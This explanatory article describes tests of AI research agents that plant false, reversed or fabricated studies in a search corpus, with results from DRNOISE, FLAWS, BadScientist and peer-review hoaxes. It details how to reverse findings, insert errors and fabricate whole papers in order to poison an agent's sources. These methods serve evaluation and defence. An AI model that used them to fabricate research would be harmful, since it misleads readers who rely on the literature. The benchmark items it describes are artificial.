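# Testing AI research agents with planted false and conflicting studies

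## What is a planted-literature test, and why not use the real literature?

A planted-literature test measures how an AI system weighs scientific evidence when some of it is false. An evaluator assembles a corpus of documents and adds one or more studies that they have altered or invented. The AI system then searches the corpus to answer a question. The evaluator knows which studies are false, and can therefore check whether the answer depends on them.

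The systems under test are research agents, which are AI systems that search for documents, read them and write an answer or report over many steps. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the commercial ones. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that anyone who runs experiments, human or machine, has an advantage because the physical world is not trying to deceive them. Research agents run no laboratory experiments and rely entirely on written accounts, which may be intended to deceive.

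### From question to report

Most research agents now run the same loop, which *AI for Auto-Research* summarises as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the loop to three tools: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent moves between searching and fetching, adding to an evidence pool $D$, until it stops. The language model then writes a report $r$ from the question $q$ and the pool ($r = f(q, D)$).

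*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process with a memory. At each step the agent holds a research state, which contains its plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. It picks an action (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), and the output updates the state. The agent writes the report from the last state. By then, a study it read early on may remain only as a line in its notes that leaves out the sample size and the odd choice of control group, and the agent can reuse that line without going back to the source.

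The agent has to judge sources at several points, with different amounts of information. It chooses which search results to open based only on titles and snippets. When it reads a study, it has to work out whether the methods support the conclusion. It also decides when to stop searching, and if it finds a confident summary early, it may stop before reaching contrary evidence. When it writes, it has to decide how to handle sources that disagree. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026), which tests agents on checking claims across sources and rejecting unsupported assumptions, found that strong agents sometimes caught a false premise but struggled when verification required combining several lines of evidence.

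The usual measures of report quality do not show whether an agent judged its sources well. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* scores a report on its factual grounding in the source pool, its consistency across sources and its completeness relative to the question. None of these measures tests whether the report's claims are true, so a report that accurately cites a fabricated trial can score well on grounding. To score judgment, the evaluator needs a separate answer key that marks which sources were wrong.

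### The real literature as an answer key

An evaluator could test an agent on real literature by picking a finding that later work overturned, giving the agent both the old and new papers, and checking which side its report takes. This sometimes works, but few findings have been settled firmly enough to grade against.

Replication, repeating a study to see whether the result recurs, is the nearest thing to a verdict, and researchers have weak incentives to attempt it. Moher (2024), in *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, surveyed 1,630 biomedical researchers. Some 57% had tried to replicate someone else's study, but 83% thought it harder to get money for that than for new work. (Only 7% of those invited gave usable answers, and people who care about replication were probably likelier to reply.)

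A finished replication often leaves the matter open as well. The SCORE project replicated 274 effects from psychology, economics and other social sciences, and used thirteen methods to judge whether a replication had succeeded. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) studied how those methods behave at typical sample sizes and concluded that one original study plus one replication often cannot support a definite conclusion. Pooling each original with its replication gave statistical evidence of an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the pooling method. An evaluator who built an answer key from those pairs could change more than a fifth of the "correct" answers by switching pooling methods.

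Published results can't always be reproduced, even from the study's own data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on independent teams that re-ran the analyses of 64 articles from one leading psychology journal. Starting from the raw data, the teams could fully reproduce 28.4% of the articles and could not reproduce 37.3%. A finding that can't be reproduced may still be true, so the evaluator doesn't know whether to label it true or false.

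If an evaluator labeled retracted papers false and all others true, some labels of each kind would be wrong. Retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, can come very late. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. *Nature* took eighteen years to retract a 2006 paper on an Alzheimer's protein that contained manipulated images. Journals never retract some flawed papers, and they retract some papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, which has no bearing on whether the result is right.

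Even with better record-keeping, a correct answer about real literature may not show whether an agent weighed the papers or recalled what it already knew. In the case of Wakefield's paper, a language model can answer that the vaccine does not cause autism without opening a document, because its training data contained the answer many times. Findings with the firmest verdicts tend to be famous, so the questions that are easiest to grade are also the ones models have read most about. Evaluators can look for findings that collapsed after a model's training ended, but there are few of these, and each stops working as a test when the next model comes out.

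### Ground truth by construction

Planting avoids this problem because the evaluator decides what is true in the corpus before writing or altering the documents. The evaluator therefore knows which reports are true without having to investigate them later.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 hand-written tasks, is a simpler version of the idea that uses business records instead of scientific papers. One task asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on schedule. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, though no single document names it as the answer. One chain runs through a vendor directory, certificate expiry dates and shipment logs, and the other through payment and gate records. The false document is a short trade-publication review that names a different firm, Orison Fabrication.

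Call the two chains $E_A$ and $E_B$, the false document $F$, and a fixed mass of background documents $B$. The agent attempts the task in two corpora:

$$D_{\text{clean}} = B \cup E_A \cup E_B, \qquad D_{\text{noisy}} = D_{\text{clean}} \cup \{F\}$$

In this paired design, the agent does the same task with and without the planted document, and the rest of the corpus stays the same. If the agent reliably names Brindle in the clean corpus and Orison in the noisy one, the planted document caused the change, perhaps partly by pushing true records down the search results. Because the evaluators made up the records, a model cannot recall the answer from training.

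Building the corpus does not quite guarantee that the answer key is correct, though. An invented finding about real chemistry might happen to be true. Reversing the conclusion of a published trial misreports that trial, but if the original was wrong, the planted version may be right about the world. Because their tasks concern the real world, Zhu and colleagues checked every intended false conclusion by hand against authoritative sources. They also had five AI models with web search examine each planted document, and kept only the documents that all five classed as misleading.

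The drawback of planted literature is that the evaluator chooses what falsehood looks like. In *DRNOISE*, the false answer always appears in a fluent summary, while the evidence for the true one is scattered across ledgers and logs. An agent that ignored any document stating the answer outright would do well on this test but badly with real literature, where good review articles often state answers outright. The filter that Zhu and colleagues used has a different bias. It keeps only claims that a web search can show to be false, so it leaves out wrong results that nobody has refuted yet, which arguably do the most damage in real science. Planted errors also reflect an evaluator's or text generator's idea of a bad study, whereas published errors come from contaminated cell lines, selective reporting and bad luck with small samples. Whether a score on planted errors predicts judgment on real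 papers therefore has to be tested.

### Four different aims

Evaluators tend to say these tests measure "robustness" or "reliability", terms that can cover at least four abilities. Suppose a planted trial reports that a supplement halves recovery time from flu, and two sound trials in the same corpus found no effect. An agent might detect the fabrication by flagging the planted trial as fake. It might resist the conclusion by not endorsing the supplement in its report. It might explain the conflict by identifying why the trials disagree. Or it might report uncertainty by stating how much confidence the evidence as a whole supports. Doing one of these well is only weak evidence that an agent can do the others.

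In experiments that Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026, research agents adopted false conclusions from planted documents, even though some of the models running them had identified those documents as misleading when asked to check. Five models checked the documents and classed all of them as misleading, but this perfect record was partly built in, because any document that a checker took for real was sent back for revision. Three of the five (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro) also ran research agents in the test. Across the systems in the paper, adding one planted document raised the average share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%.

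Conversely, an agent can resist a planted trial because its searches never returned the trial, or because the model had already learned that the supplement does not work. Both cases count as successes under the adoption rate, which is the share of reports that endorse the planted conclusion. This rate measures resistance and should not be used to measure the other three.

An agent can also reject a false answer without finding the true one. *DRNOISE* defines the difference using the set of answers still compatible with the true records the agent has seen so far. The agent has refuted the false answer once that answer drops out of the set, and has identified the true answer once only one member remains. A single late-delivery record is enough to eliminate Orison, but to name Brindle, the agent must also rule out every other supplier. An agent that stops in between ought to report that Orison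 fails the test and that the answer remains open, but a benchmark that accepts only a single firm's name gives no credit for that report. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) addresses the neglected aim of reporting uncertainty with an agent designed to estimate and calibrate its confidence. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely turn out to be true.

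Explaining a conflict between studies matters most when none of them is fake. Two sound trials can disagree because one enrolled older patients or gave a lower dose, and an agent that has learned to look for fabricated studies may then wrongly call one of the trials fake.

### Hoaxes and planted errors in peer review

Researchers ran tests of this kind on human reviewers decades before research agents existed. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal a fictitious experiment on whether rewards undermine children's interest in a task. All the referees received the same methods section. For two groups, Mahoney swapped the labels on the curves so that one group saw results supporting the behaviourist view and the other saw results contradicting it. Referees rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 when the results supported that view and 2.4 when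 they contradicted it. The most telling result came from an accidental typing error that had the experimenter dividing eight children into groups of three. The error was noticed by 25% of the referees who saw supportive results and 71.4% of those who saw contradictory ones. Each group had only about a dozen referees, so the exact percentages should be given little weight.

Medical journals later planted errors in papers to test peer reviewers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, whether or not they knew the authors' names or had to sign their reports. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors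 into each of three published trials and tested whether a short course would help reviewers for the *BMJ*. It helped slightly, but the benefit was no longer apparent after six months. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers.

Science News' *Journal bias* describes a similar experiment in which surgeon Seth Leopold's team planted five errors in a manuscript and varied only whether the result was positive. Reviewers caught an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

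These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer from a *BMJ* test with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to continue if the journal wanted more. The rejection figures from the 2004 trial also suggest this. For the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection after reporting an average of just over two of the nine major errors. A reviewer can miss most of a paper's errors and still reach the right decision about it. Schroter and colleagues also found that some reviewers had traced the manuscripts to the published originals, then either assumed that the work must be good or guessed that someone had corrupted it and looked harder. Anyone testing an agent with web access should worry about the same problem.

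The best-known hoax came in 2013, when the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fake paper about an anticancer compound from lichen to 304 open-access journals for *Science*. By the time his article appeared, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 of the submissions drew comments on the scientific flaws, and here too detecting the problem was not always enough, because editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Bohannon sent no sound paper to the same journals for comparison, so we can't tell which of the accepting journals judged the paper badly and which would have accepted anything for a fee. Some of the 98 rejections may also have come from editors who reject most submissions.

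## How are false and conflicting studies made?

Evaluators can make false studies by changing one number in a published paper, writing every document in the corpus, or doing something in between. Inventing more gives them more control over the test but makes the corpus less like real science. With any of these methods, they have to prepare the answer key carefully.

In an invented study, for example, a laboratory dries baker's yeast in a solution of trehalose, a sugar, and dries the same strain in plain water. It makes eight batches each way, stores them for 30 days, rewets them and examines 50 cells from each batch. Of the cells dried with trehalose, 64% are alive, compared with 32% of those dried in water. The trehalose cells also leak half as much protein, which suggests that the sugar protected their membranes. The researchers conclude that trehalose improves the survival of dried yeast,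 and the evaluator's answer key marks that conclusion as true.

### Changing a value or a direction

The smallest useful change swaps the two survival figures, so that trehalose seems to halve survival. The strain, storage time, sample size and prose all stay the same, so an agent that treats the two versions differently must be responding to the result.

A careful reader of the reversed paper could notice that the trehalose cells died more often yet leaked less protein. If the evaluator also reverses the leakage figures and rewrites the explanation, the reader can't tell from the paper alone that the result is false and has to compare it with other studies. The evaluator should also remove the original paper from the corpus, because two papers with identically worded methods and opposite results look like tampering.

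Reversing a study's finding cleanly takes more than changing one word. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and its instructions to editors make a good checklist. The editor changes the main result and leaves the background and methods alone. The altered abstract must be wrong about the brain without contradicting itself, so an editor who changes one "increases" to "decreases" must also change every later phrase that reveals the original result. The new result must also be incompatible with the old one. If an abstract reports activity in the hippocampus, writing "striatum" instead does not guarantee a falsehood, because the striatum may also have been active and the researchers may have had no reason to mention it. GPT-4 wrote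 100 of the 300 test cases, and the team had to warn it about mistakes from earlier attempts, such as contradicting the paper's conclusion or altering a minor finding and leaving the main one intact.

Test-takers saw both versions of an abstract and had to pick the real one. The language models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have relied partly on how well the result fitted the background and methods. A research agent could likewise reject a reversed study because its result looks unlikely, without weighing any of the contrary evidence in the corpus.

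*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) describes a set of 6,962 true claims about trial results and 6,962 false ones that differ from them only in direction. For example, if a trial found that vitamin A raised serum iron compared with placebo, the false claim is that vitamin A lowered it. A finding of no difference has no single opposite, so claims about trials with that result are labeled "uncertain" instead.

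Editing a number may make a paper false without changing the answer to the question, as when 64% becomes 58% in the yeast paper. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, altered signs, subscripts and numbers in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, as part of a larger test of AI reviewers. One model proposed the edits. A second removed any that a reader would take for a typo, for example because the paper never used the number again, and any that left the statement true, such as a new parameter value still within its permitted range. The researchers then checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand, ten of each of the four types in their test. They judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. The doubtful cases were mostly edited numbers and edited empirical claims.

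Evaluators can also keep a study's result and rename the treatment it tested. A language model has probably read that trehalose protects yeast, so it may reject the reversed paper from memory. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by renaming the treatments in real clinical trials. They began with 203 questions that reviewers at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had already answered from published trials. A model replaced the treatment's name throughout each question and its trial reports with one of four substitutes: a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a different medical treatment, an ordinary object or a toxic substance. The trial data stayed the same, so the reviewers' answers still recorded what the evidence supported. The team checked the nonsense words against a dictionary and Wikipedia, had a physician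 compare the medical substitutes with the originals, and inspected 50 samples of each kind to check that the new name had replaced the old one in every trial.

Renaming works for null results, which made up 46.3% of the answers, but it turns some trials into nonsense. One model, given a trial of a SIM card, decided that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Renaming also changes what it means to match the answer key. Nobody knows whether blirbex works, so an agent is right to follow the trials. An agent that accepts a trial showing benefits from mustard gas makes a mistake it could have avoided without reading the trial. The nine models in the experiment, among them GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly followed the trials whatever the substitute. Even under instructions to be sceptical, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points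 higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments.

### Inserting an error into a sound paper

An inserted error leaves the paper's conclusion unchanged but breaks the argument for it. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tried this with 13 short computer-science papers that they wrote themselves, each with one deliberate mistake. They showed GPT-4 an example of the kind of error to look for, in which a paper claims that searching a sorted list of $m$ numbers takes $\sqrt{m}$ comparisons and that no method can do better, although binary search takes only about $\log m$. GPT-4 found the error in seven of the 13 papers, counting a paper as a success if any of nine attempts succeeded. Eight other models of the time found none. The six papers whose errors GPT-4 missed all lacked a complete proof, so finding those errors would have required outside knowledge that the claim was wrong.

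Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *FLAWS* and applied it to published work. They used 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, choosing ones first posted after January 2025 so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. They wanted peer-reviewed papers to limit the number of genuine mistakes, since a model would get no credit for finding one.

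Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each read the source files of all 623 papers and listed each paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim it listed, the model rewrote one or more passages to undermine it, and returned the original text, the new text and an explanation of the error. Its instructions were to introduce a conceptual mistake that the paper's authors might really have made, that fitted the surrounding text, and that an expert could find from the text alone.

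Most of the work went into filtering out unsuitable errors. A fresh copy of the same model removed edits whose wording revealed that they were errors, or that only pointed out an existing weakness. It also removed errors that it judged an AI reviewer would catch more than about 20% of the time. A program then searched the source file for each original passage as the model had quoted it, and dropped the error if the closest match was less than 90% similar, which usually meant that the model had misquoted the paper. For the remaining errors, the model listed every other passage that the edit had made wrong, since a change to an algorithm can undermine a result stated many pages later. Finally, another fresh copy was told that one of the claims in the altered paper had been broken, and tried to find the error. The team discarded any error that this copy found.

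| Errors remaining in *FLAWS* | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the model's estimate of difficulty | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After matching to the source file | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After the model's own search for the error | 1,560 | 632 |
| After conversion to PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Kept, one per paper | 448 | 265 |

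One of the altered papers concerned groups of dishonest reviewers who bid to review each other's conference submissions. The assignment system gave each pairing of reviewer and paper a score $S$, based on the similarity $T$ between the paper and the reviewer's own work. A bid ($b = 1$) doubled the score in the original, and in the altered version added a small constant:

$$S_{\text{original}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,T \cdot 2^{b}, \qquad S_{\text{altered}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,T + 0.1\,b$$

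At a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but in the altered version it raises the score only to 0.36. The text still reported that colluders obtained up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which is hard to explain with bids that weak. Grok 4 flagged the formula, but only as its sixth choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the error, did not include it among the four passages it listed.

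Human checkers judged 53 of 59 errors from Gemini and 57 of 59 from GPT-5 to be valid. The others restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had.

The models received the PDFs and could flag up to ten passages per paper, ranked by seriousness. GPT-5 found the error in 39.1% of the papers, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 in 35.2%, Grok 4 in 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%. GPT-5 also did best when only the first choice counted, finding the error in 9% of the papers.

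These scores from late 2025 are low partly because the filters were designed to remove easy errors. They removed 93% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote, so the 39.1% score doesn't show how many mistakes GPT-5 would catch in ordinary papers. GPT-5 also flagged nine passages in a typical paper, and nobody checked whether the other eight were fair criticisms.

Newer models did much better on a similar test that did not select for errors its own generator had missed. In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5, running inside a reviewing program called OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the errors they had inserted into 24 papers. It found 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design but only 47.3% of the small mathematical edits. Problems with the test may explain some of the missed mathematical edits, because many of the doubtful cases in the hand check were edited numbers.

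Inserting an error into a paper does not make its conclusion false. The experiments on colluding reviewers really did use the stronger bids, so their finding stands whatever formula the altered version contains. An agent that repeated the finding would be correct, even though it had missed a serious flaw. Inserted errors are therefore suited to testing whether an agent notices bad reasoning. To test whether an agent adopts false conclusions, an evaluator has to change the conclusion too and make sure the rest of the corpus contradicts it.

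### Deleting what made a study sound

Inserted mistakes can also be too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. The first version of the test was too easy to show differences between the AI reviewers, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. The deletions included a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed and the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

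Litvak ran the systems in March and June 2026. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services, and the other systems are general-purpose models.

| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
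| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors. Litvak did not check whether the comments that caught no error were correct, so part of the ranking may reflect how much each system wrote. A difference of a few errors between systems means little in a set of 100.

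Together the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of pre-registration (the researchers' public plan, filed in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those passages, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system raised this possibility. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying deleted text even when given both versions of the document.

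Suppose the evaluator deletes the plain-water batches from the yeast paper. The conclusion that trehalose improved survival remains, as does the figure of 64%. A careful reader would notice that there is no control group to compare the 64% with. A smaller deletion is harder to notice. If the study had also included batches dried with table sugar, the evaluator could delete only those. Trehalose would still do better than water, but the paper would give no reason to prefer it to another sugar.

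The conclusion about trehalose is still true in the corpus after either deletion, so the answer key should mark the paper as inadequate support for that conclusion. A different, sound study has to settle the question. The evaluator also has to search the abstract, captions and appendices for references to the deleted material, because a figure legend that still mentions a water control would reveal the deletion.

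Deletions are realistic, since real authors often leave out details for lack of space, but for the same reason it is debatable whether a deletion counts as an error. A reviewer who lets a missing sentence pass may reasonably be assuming that the researchers did the obvious thing. Someone has to judge whether each deletion really damages the paper, and Litvak only spot-checked the 100 errors.

### Fabricating a whole paper

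An evaluator who writes a paper from scratch can choose its topic, methods and result, and no agent can trace it to a published original. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write whole papers on AI topics without running any experiments. They prompted it to use one of five kinds of deception, or all five together. For each topic, the system made up results, drew charts from them and wrote a paper around the charts. It kept only papers that compiled and had the usual sections.

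Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper, and the team averaged their scores. The team used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, to set two acceptance thresholds. The strict threshold, a score of 7, came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of 31.73%. The lenient threshold, 6.667, was the lowest score at which real papers had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

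| Deception in *BadScientist* | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, lenient threshold | At least one reviewer questioned integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvement over existing methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics and promised data links | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Highly polished writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
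| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

If the calibration is right, papers that exaggerated their gains passed the strict threshold about twice as often as real submissions. Concerns about a paper's integrity often had little effect on its score. The model o3 raised most of these concerns, but it still gave acceptable scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the kind of deception.

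The team also asked the reviewers directly whether papers were fabricated, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best result was 67%, from o3 when it both wrote a review and looked for fabrication. It caught 81.6% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 44.9% of the real ones. When it only looked for fabrication, it caught 98% and wrongly flagged 84%. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers when it did both tasks. All three models tested date from 2025, so current models may do better. The fabricated papers were machine-written and the real ones were conference papers, so a reviewer might also partly tell them apart by style.

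Jiang and colleagues knew that no experiment had taken place, but not that the conclusions were false, because an invented method might work as well as its invented results suggest. This uncertainty hardly matters in a test of reviewers, since accepting made-up data is a mistake either way. A test of research agents on a real-world question also needs the outside checks that Zhu and colleagues made.

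For the yeast question, the evaluator could fabricate a replication in which a second laboratory uses the same strain, storage time and batch sizes, and finds that 31.6% of cells survive with trehalose and 63.9% without. A careful reader could work out that 31.6% is impossible, because eight batches of 50 make 400 cells, and neither 126 nor 127 out of 400 rounds to that figure. The reader might also notice that an experiment with 30 days of storage supposedly took three weeks, or that the paper links to data nobody has posted.

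A more careful fabrication would have none of these faults, which makes the answer key harder to write. If the corpus contains one sound study and one flawless fake, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the best available answer is to report an unresolved conflict. An evaluator who wants "trehalose helps" to be the only correct answer must add other sound studies that support it or leave a detectable fault in the fake.

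### Inventing a world of documents

An evaluator can also invent the subject, so that no published fact contradicts the answer key and no model has seen the answer in training. They might replace trehalose with an invented sugar, make up a yeast strain, and write every experiment and review about the two. The Synthetic Web benchmark invents a whole world. *DRNOISE* invents only part of its corpus, mixing 1,650 made-up business records and 100 false summaries into a shared background corpus from another benchmark.

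Once the evaluator has invented everything, they have to make the world consistent. For each task in *DRNOISE*, the researchers checked that both chains of true records led to the same single answer, and that the false summary gave a different answer and never mentioned the true one. Let $\omega$ stand for any complete state of affairs in the invented world, and $g(\omega)$ for the answer to the question in that state. With $E_A$ and $E_B$ as the two chains, $a^*$ as the true answer and $\tilde a$ as the false one, the checks amount to

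$$\{g(\omega) : \omega \models E_A\} = \{g(\omega) : \omega \models E_B\} = \{a^*\}, \qquad \tilde a \neq a^*$$

The answer $a^*$ follows from either chain alone. Writing two chains also helps evaluators catch their own mistakes, because an error in one chain will often make the two disagree.

It is easy to write a question that lacks a unique answer. Suppose the question is which sugar best protects the imaginary strain, and the documents compare four. Unless the evaluator specifies that only those four are candidates, an agent cannot rule out an untested fifth. The records must also cover all four well enough to rank them. *DRNOISE* requires a defined set of candidates and sufficiently complete records for any task that involves selecting, ranking, listing or adding up.

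The false document also has to contradict the true ones on the same question, under the same conditions. If the true records cover 30 days of storage and the planted summary covers 90, both could be right, because a sugar might protect yeast for 30 days but not for 90. The evaluator would then have created a contextual disagreement by accident, and an agent that correctly reported both results would lose marks.

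An invented world also offers less background knowledge than a real field. A biologist who reads that trehalose kills dried yeast may doubt the result because it doesn't fit what they know about membranes, other sugars and other organisms. Nobody can judge a claim about an imaginary sugar this way unless the evaluator also writes the background chemistry. A test in an invented world can measure how well an agent compares documents, but not how well it uses knowledge of the subject to judge them.

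## What happens when one false document enters the corpus?

An agent that gets a question wrong in a corpus containing a false document may have believed the document or found the question too hard. The paired design distinguishes these explanations by also testing the same agent on the question without the document. Two experiments from 2026 used this design on a large scale. *DRNOISE* added a false summary to business records, and *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) put a false article at the top of the search results in an invented internet. In both, the agents lost most of their right answers when a single false document was added.

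### Reading a paired result

The two corpora differ only in the added document, so any consistent difference between an agent's answers must come from that document. The document can change the answers even if the agent doesn't believe it, because it can push true records down the search results or change what the agent searches for next and how soon it stops. The comparison measures all these effects together, and an evaluator who wants to separate them has to read the search logs.

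An agent's answer can also change by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. Some right answers would turn wrong on a second run with the same corpus, even if nobody had planted anything. For its main results, *DRNOISE* therefore ran every model three times in each corpus. It also separately counted the wrong answers that matched the planted document. An agent that fails by chance might name any supplier or none, so chance is a poor explanation if the agent names the planted one in task after task.

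The resulting score is called conditional deference. Let $C$ be the set of tasks that the agent solves in the clean corpus, and $D$ the set of tasks to which it gives the planted answer once the false document is there. For one run of GPT-5.4, the score was

$$\text{conditional deference} = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C|} = \frac{68}{81} \approx 84\%$$

GPT-5.4 solved 81 of the 100 tasks with the clean corpus. With a false document added, it gave the planted answer on 68 of those 81, answered 12 correctly again, and gave a different wrong answer on one. It also gave the planted answer on all 19 tasks it had previously failed, for a total of 87 out of 100. Mistakes this uniform suggest that the agent adopted the planted answers and wasn't merely confused by the extra document.

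Counting only solved tasks matters most for weak models. Qwen3-32B switched to the planted answer on 61.3% of the few tasks it could solve. Its solve rate across all tasks fell only about seven points, from 13% in the clean corpus to 5.7% with the false document present, which could be mistaken for robustness. Yes/no questions could inflate the scores, since any wrong answer to them matches the planted one. *DRNOISE* has ten of these, but leaving them out raises GPT-5.4's score to at least 62 out of 71, or 87%.

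### A false summary among business records

The 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* come in ten kinds, including choosing a supplier, finding the latest qualifying date, ranking three candidates and adding up costs from separate ledgers. Each task has two chains of true records and one false summary, as in the Brindle Components task. The agents could search up to 100 times, and each search returned excerpts from five documents.

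| Model (tests published July 2026) | Right, clean corpus | Right, false document added | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

These figures are averages over three runs, so GPT-5.4's deference is 80.4% here rather than the 84% from the single run used as the baseline for the follow-up experiments. Skill at the tasks did not predict resistance very well. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well in the clean corpus, but MiMo kept almost none of its right answers once the false document was added.

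The effect also appeared with a different agent program and a different search engine. When GPT-5.4 ran inside MiroFlow, another research agent, its score fell from 70% to 22%. With a search engine that matches keywords instead of meaning, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean corpus, and it switched to the planted answer on all 23.

The evaluators then changed the apparent source of the false claim by rewriting the original trade-publication review as an anonymous forum post and as an official audit report.

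| Source of the false claim | Right answers (of 100) | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| Trade review | 12 | 84.0% |
| Audit report | 12 | 82.7% |

GPT-5.4 followed the anonymous forum post less often, but still chose it over the records in more than half the tasks it could solve. The post was also worded tentatively, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the anonymity from that of the hedging. The audit report misled the agent no more often than the trade review did, perhaps because the review already misled it in nearly every task where that was possible.

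Some instructions to be careful helped much more than others. A general reminder to check the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching after the first plausible answer raised the number of right answers from 12 to 28. Warning the agent that some documents might be summaries that state an answer outright, and telling it to prefer the underlying records, raised GPT-5.4's right answers to 67 and lowered its conditional deference to 19.8%. A third version, which required at least two records to support any answer, worked about as well (64 right, 21.0% deference).

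The two specific instructions more or less describe the trap, but someone who deploys an agent on real literature doesn't know in advance what form the falsehood will take. The instructions also had no downside in this corpus, because the only document that stated an answer outright was false, and *DRNOISE* doesn't measure how often an agent rejects true documents. Still, the jump from 12 to 67 shows that GPT-5.4 could find and use the records in most tasks, but usually didn't without the instructions.

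### Finding the evidence and weighing it

An agent could fail these tasks because it never collects the records that refute the false document, or because it collects them but gives them too little weight. To distinguish these causes, the evaluators removed the search tool and gave GPT-5.4 all the records for each task. It answered all 100 questions correctly. When they added the false summary to these records, it answered 91 correctly and gave the planted answer to eight.

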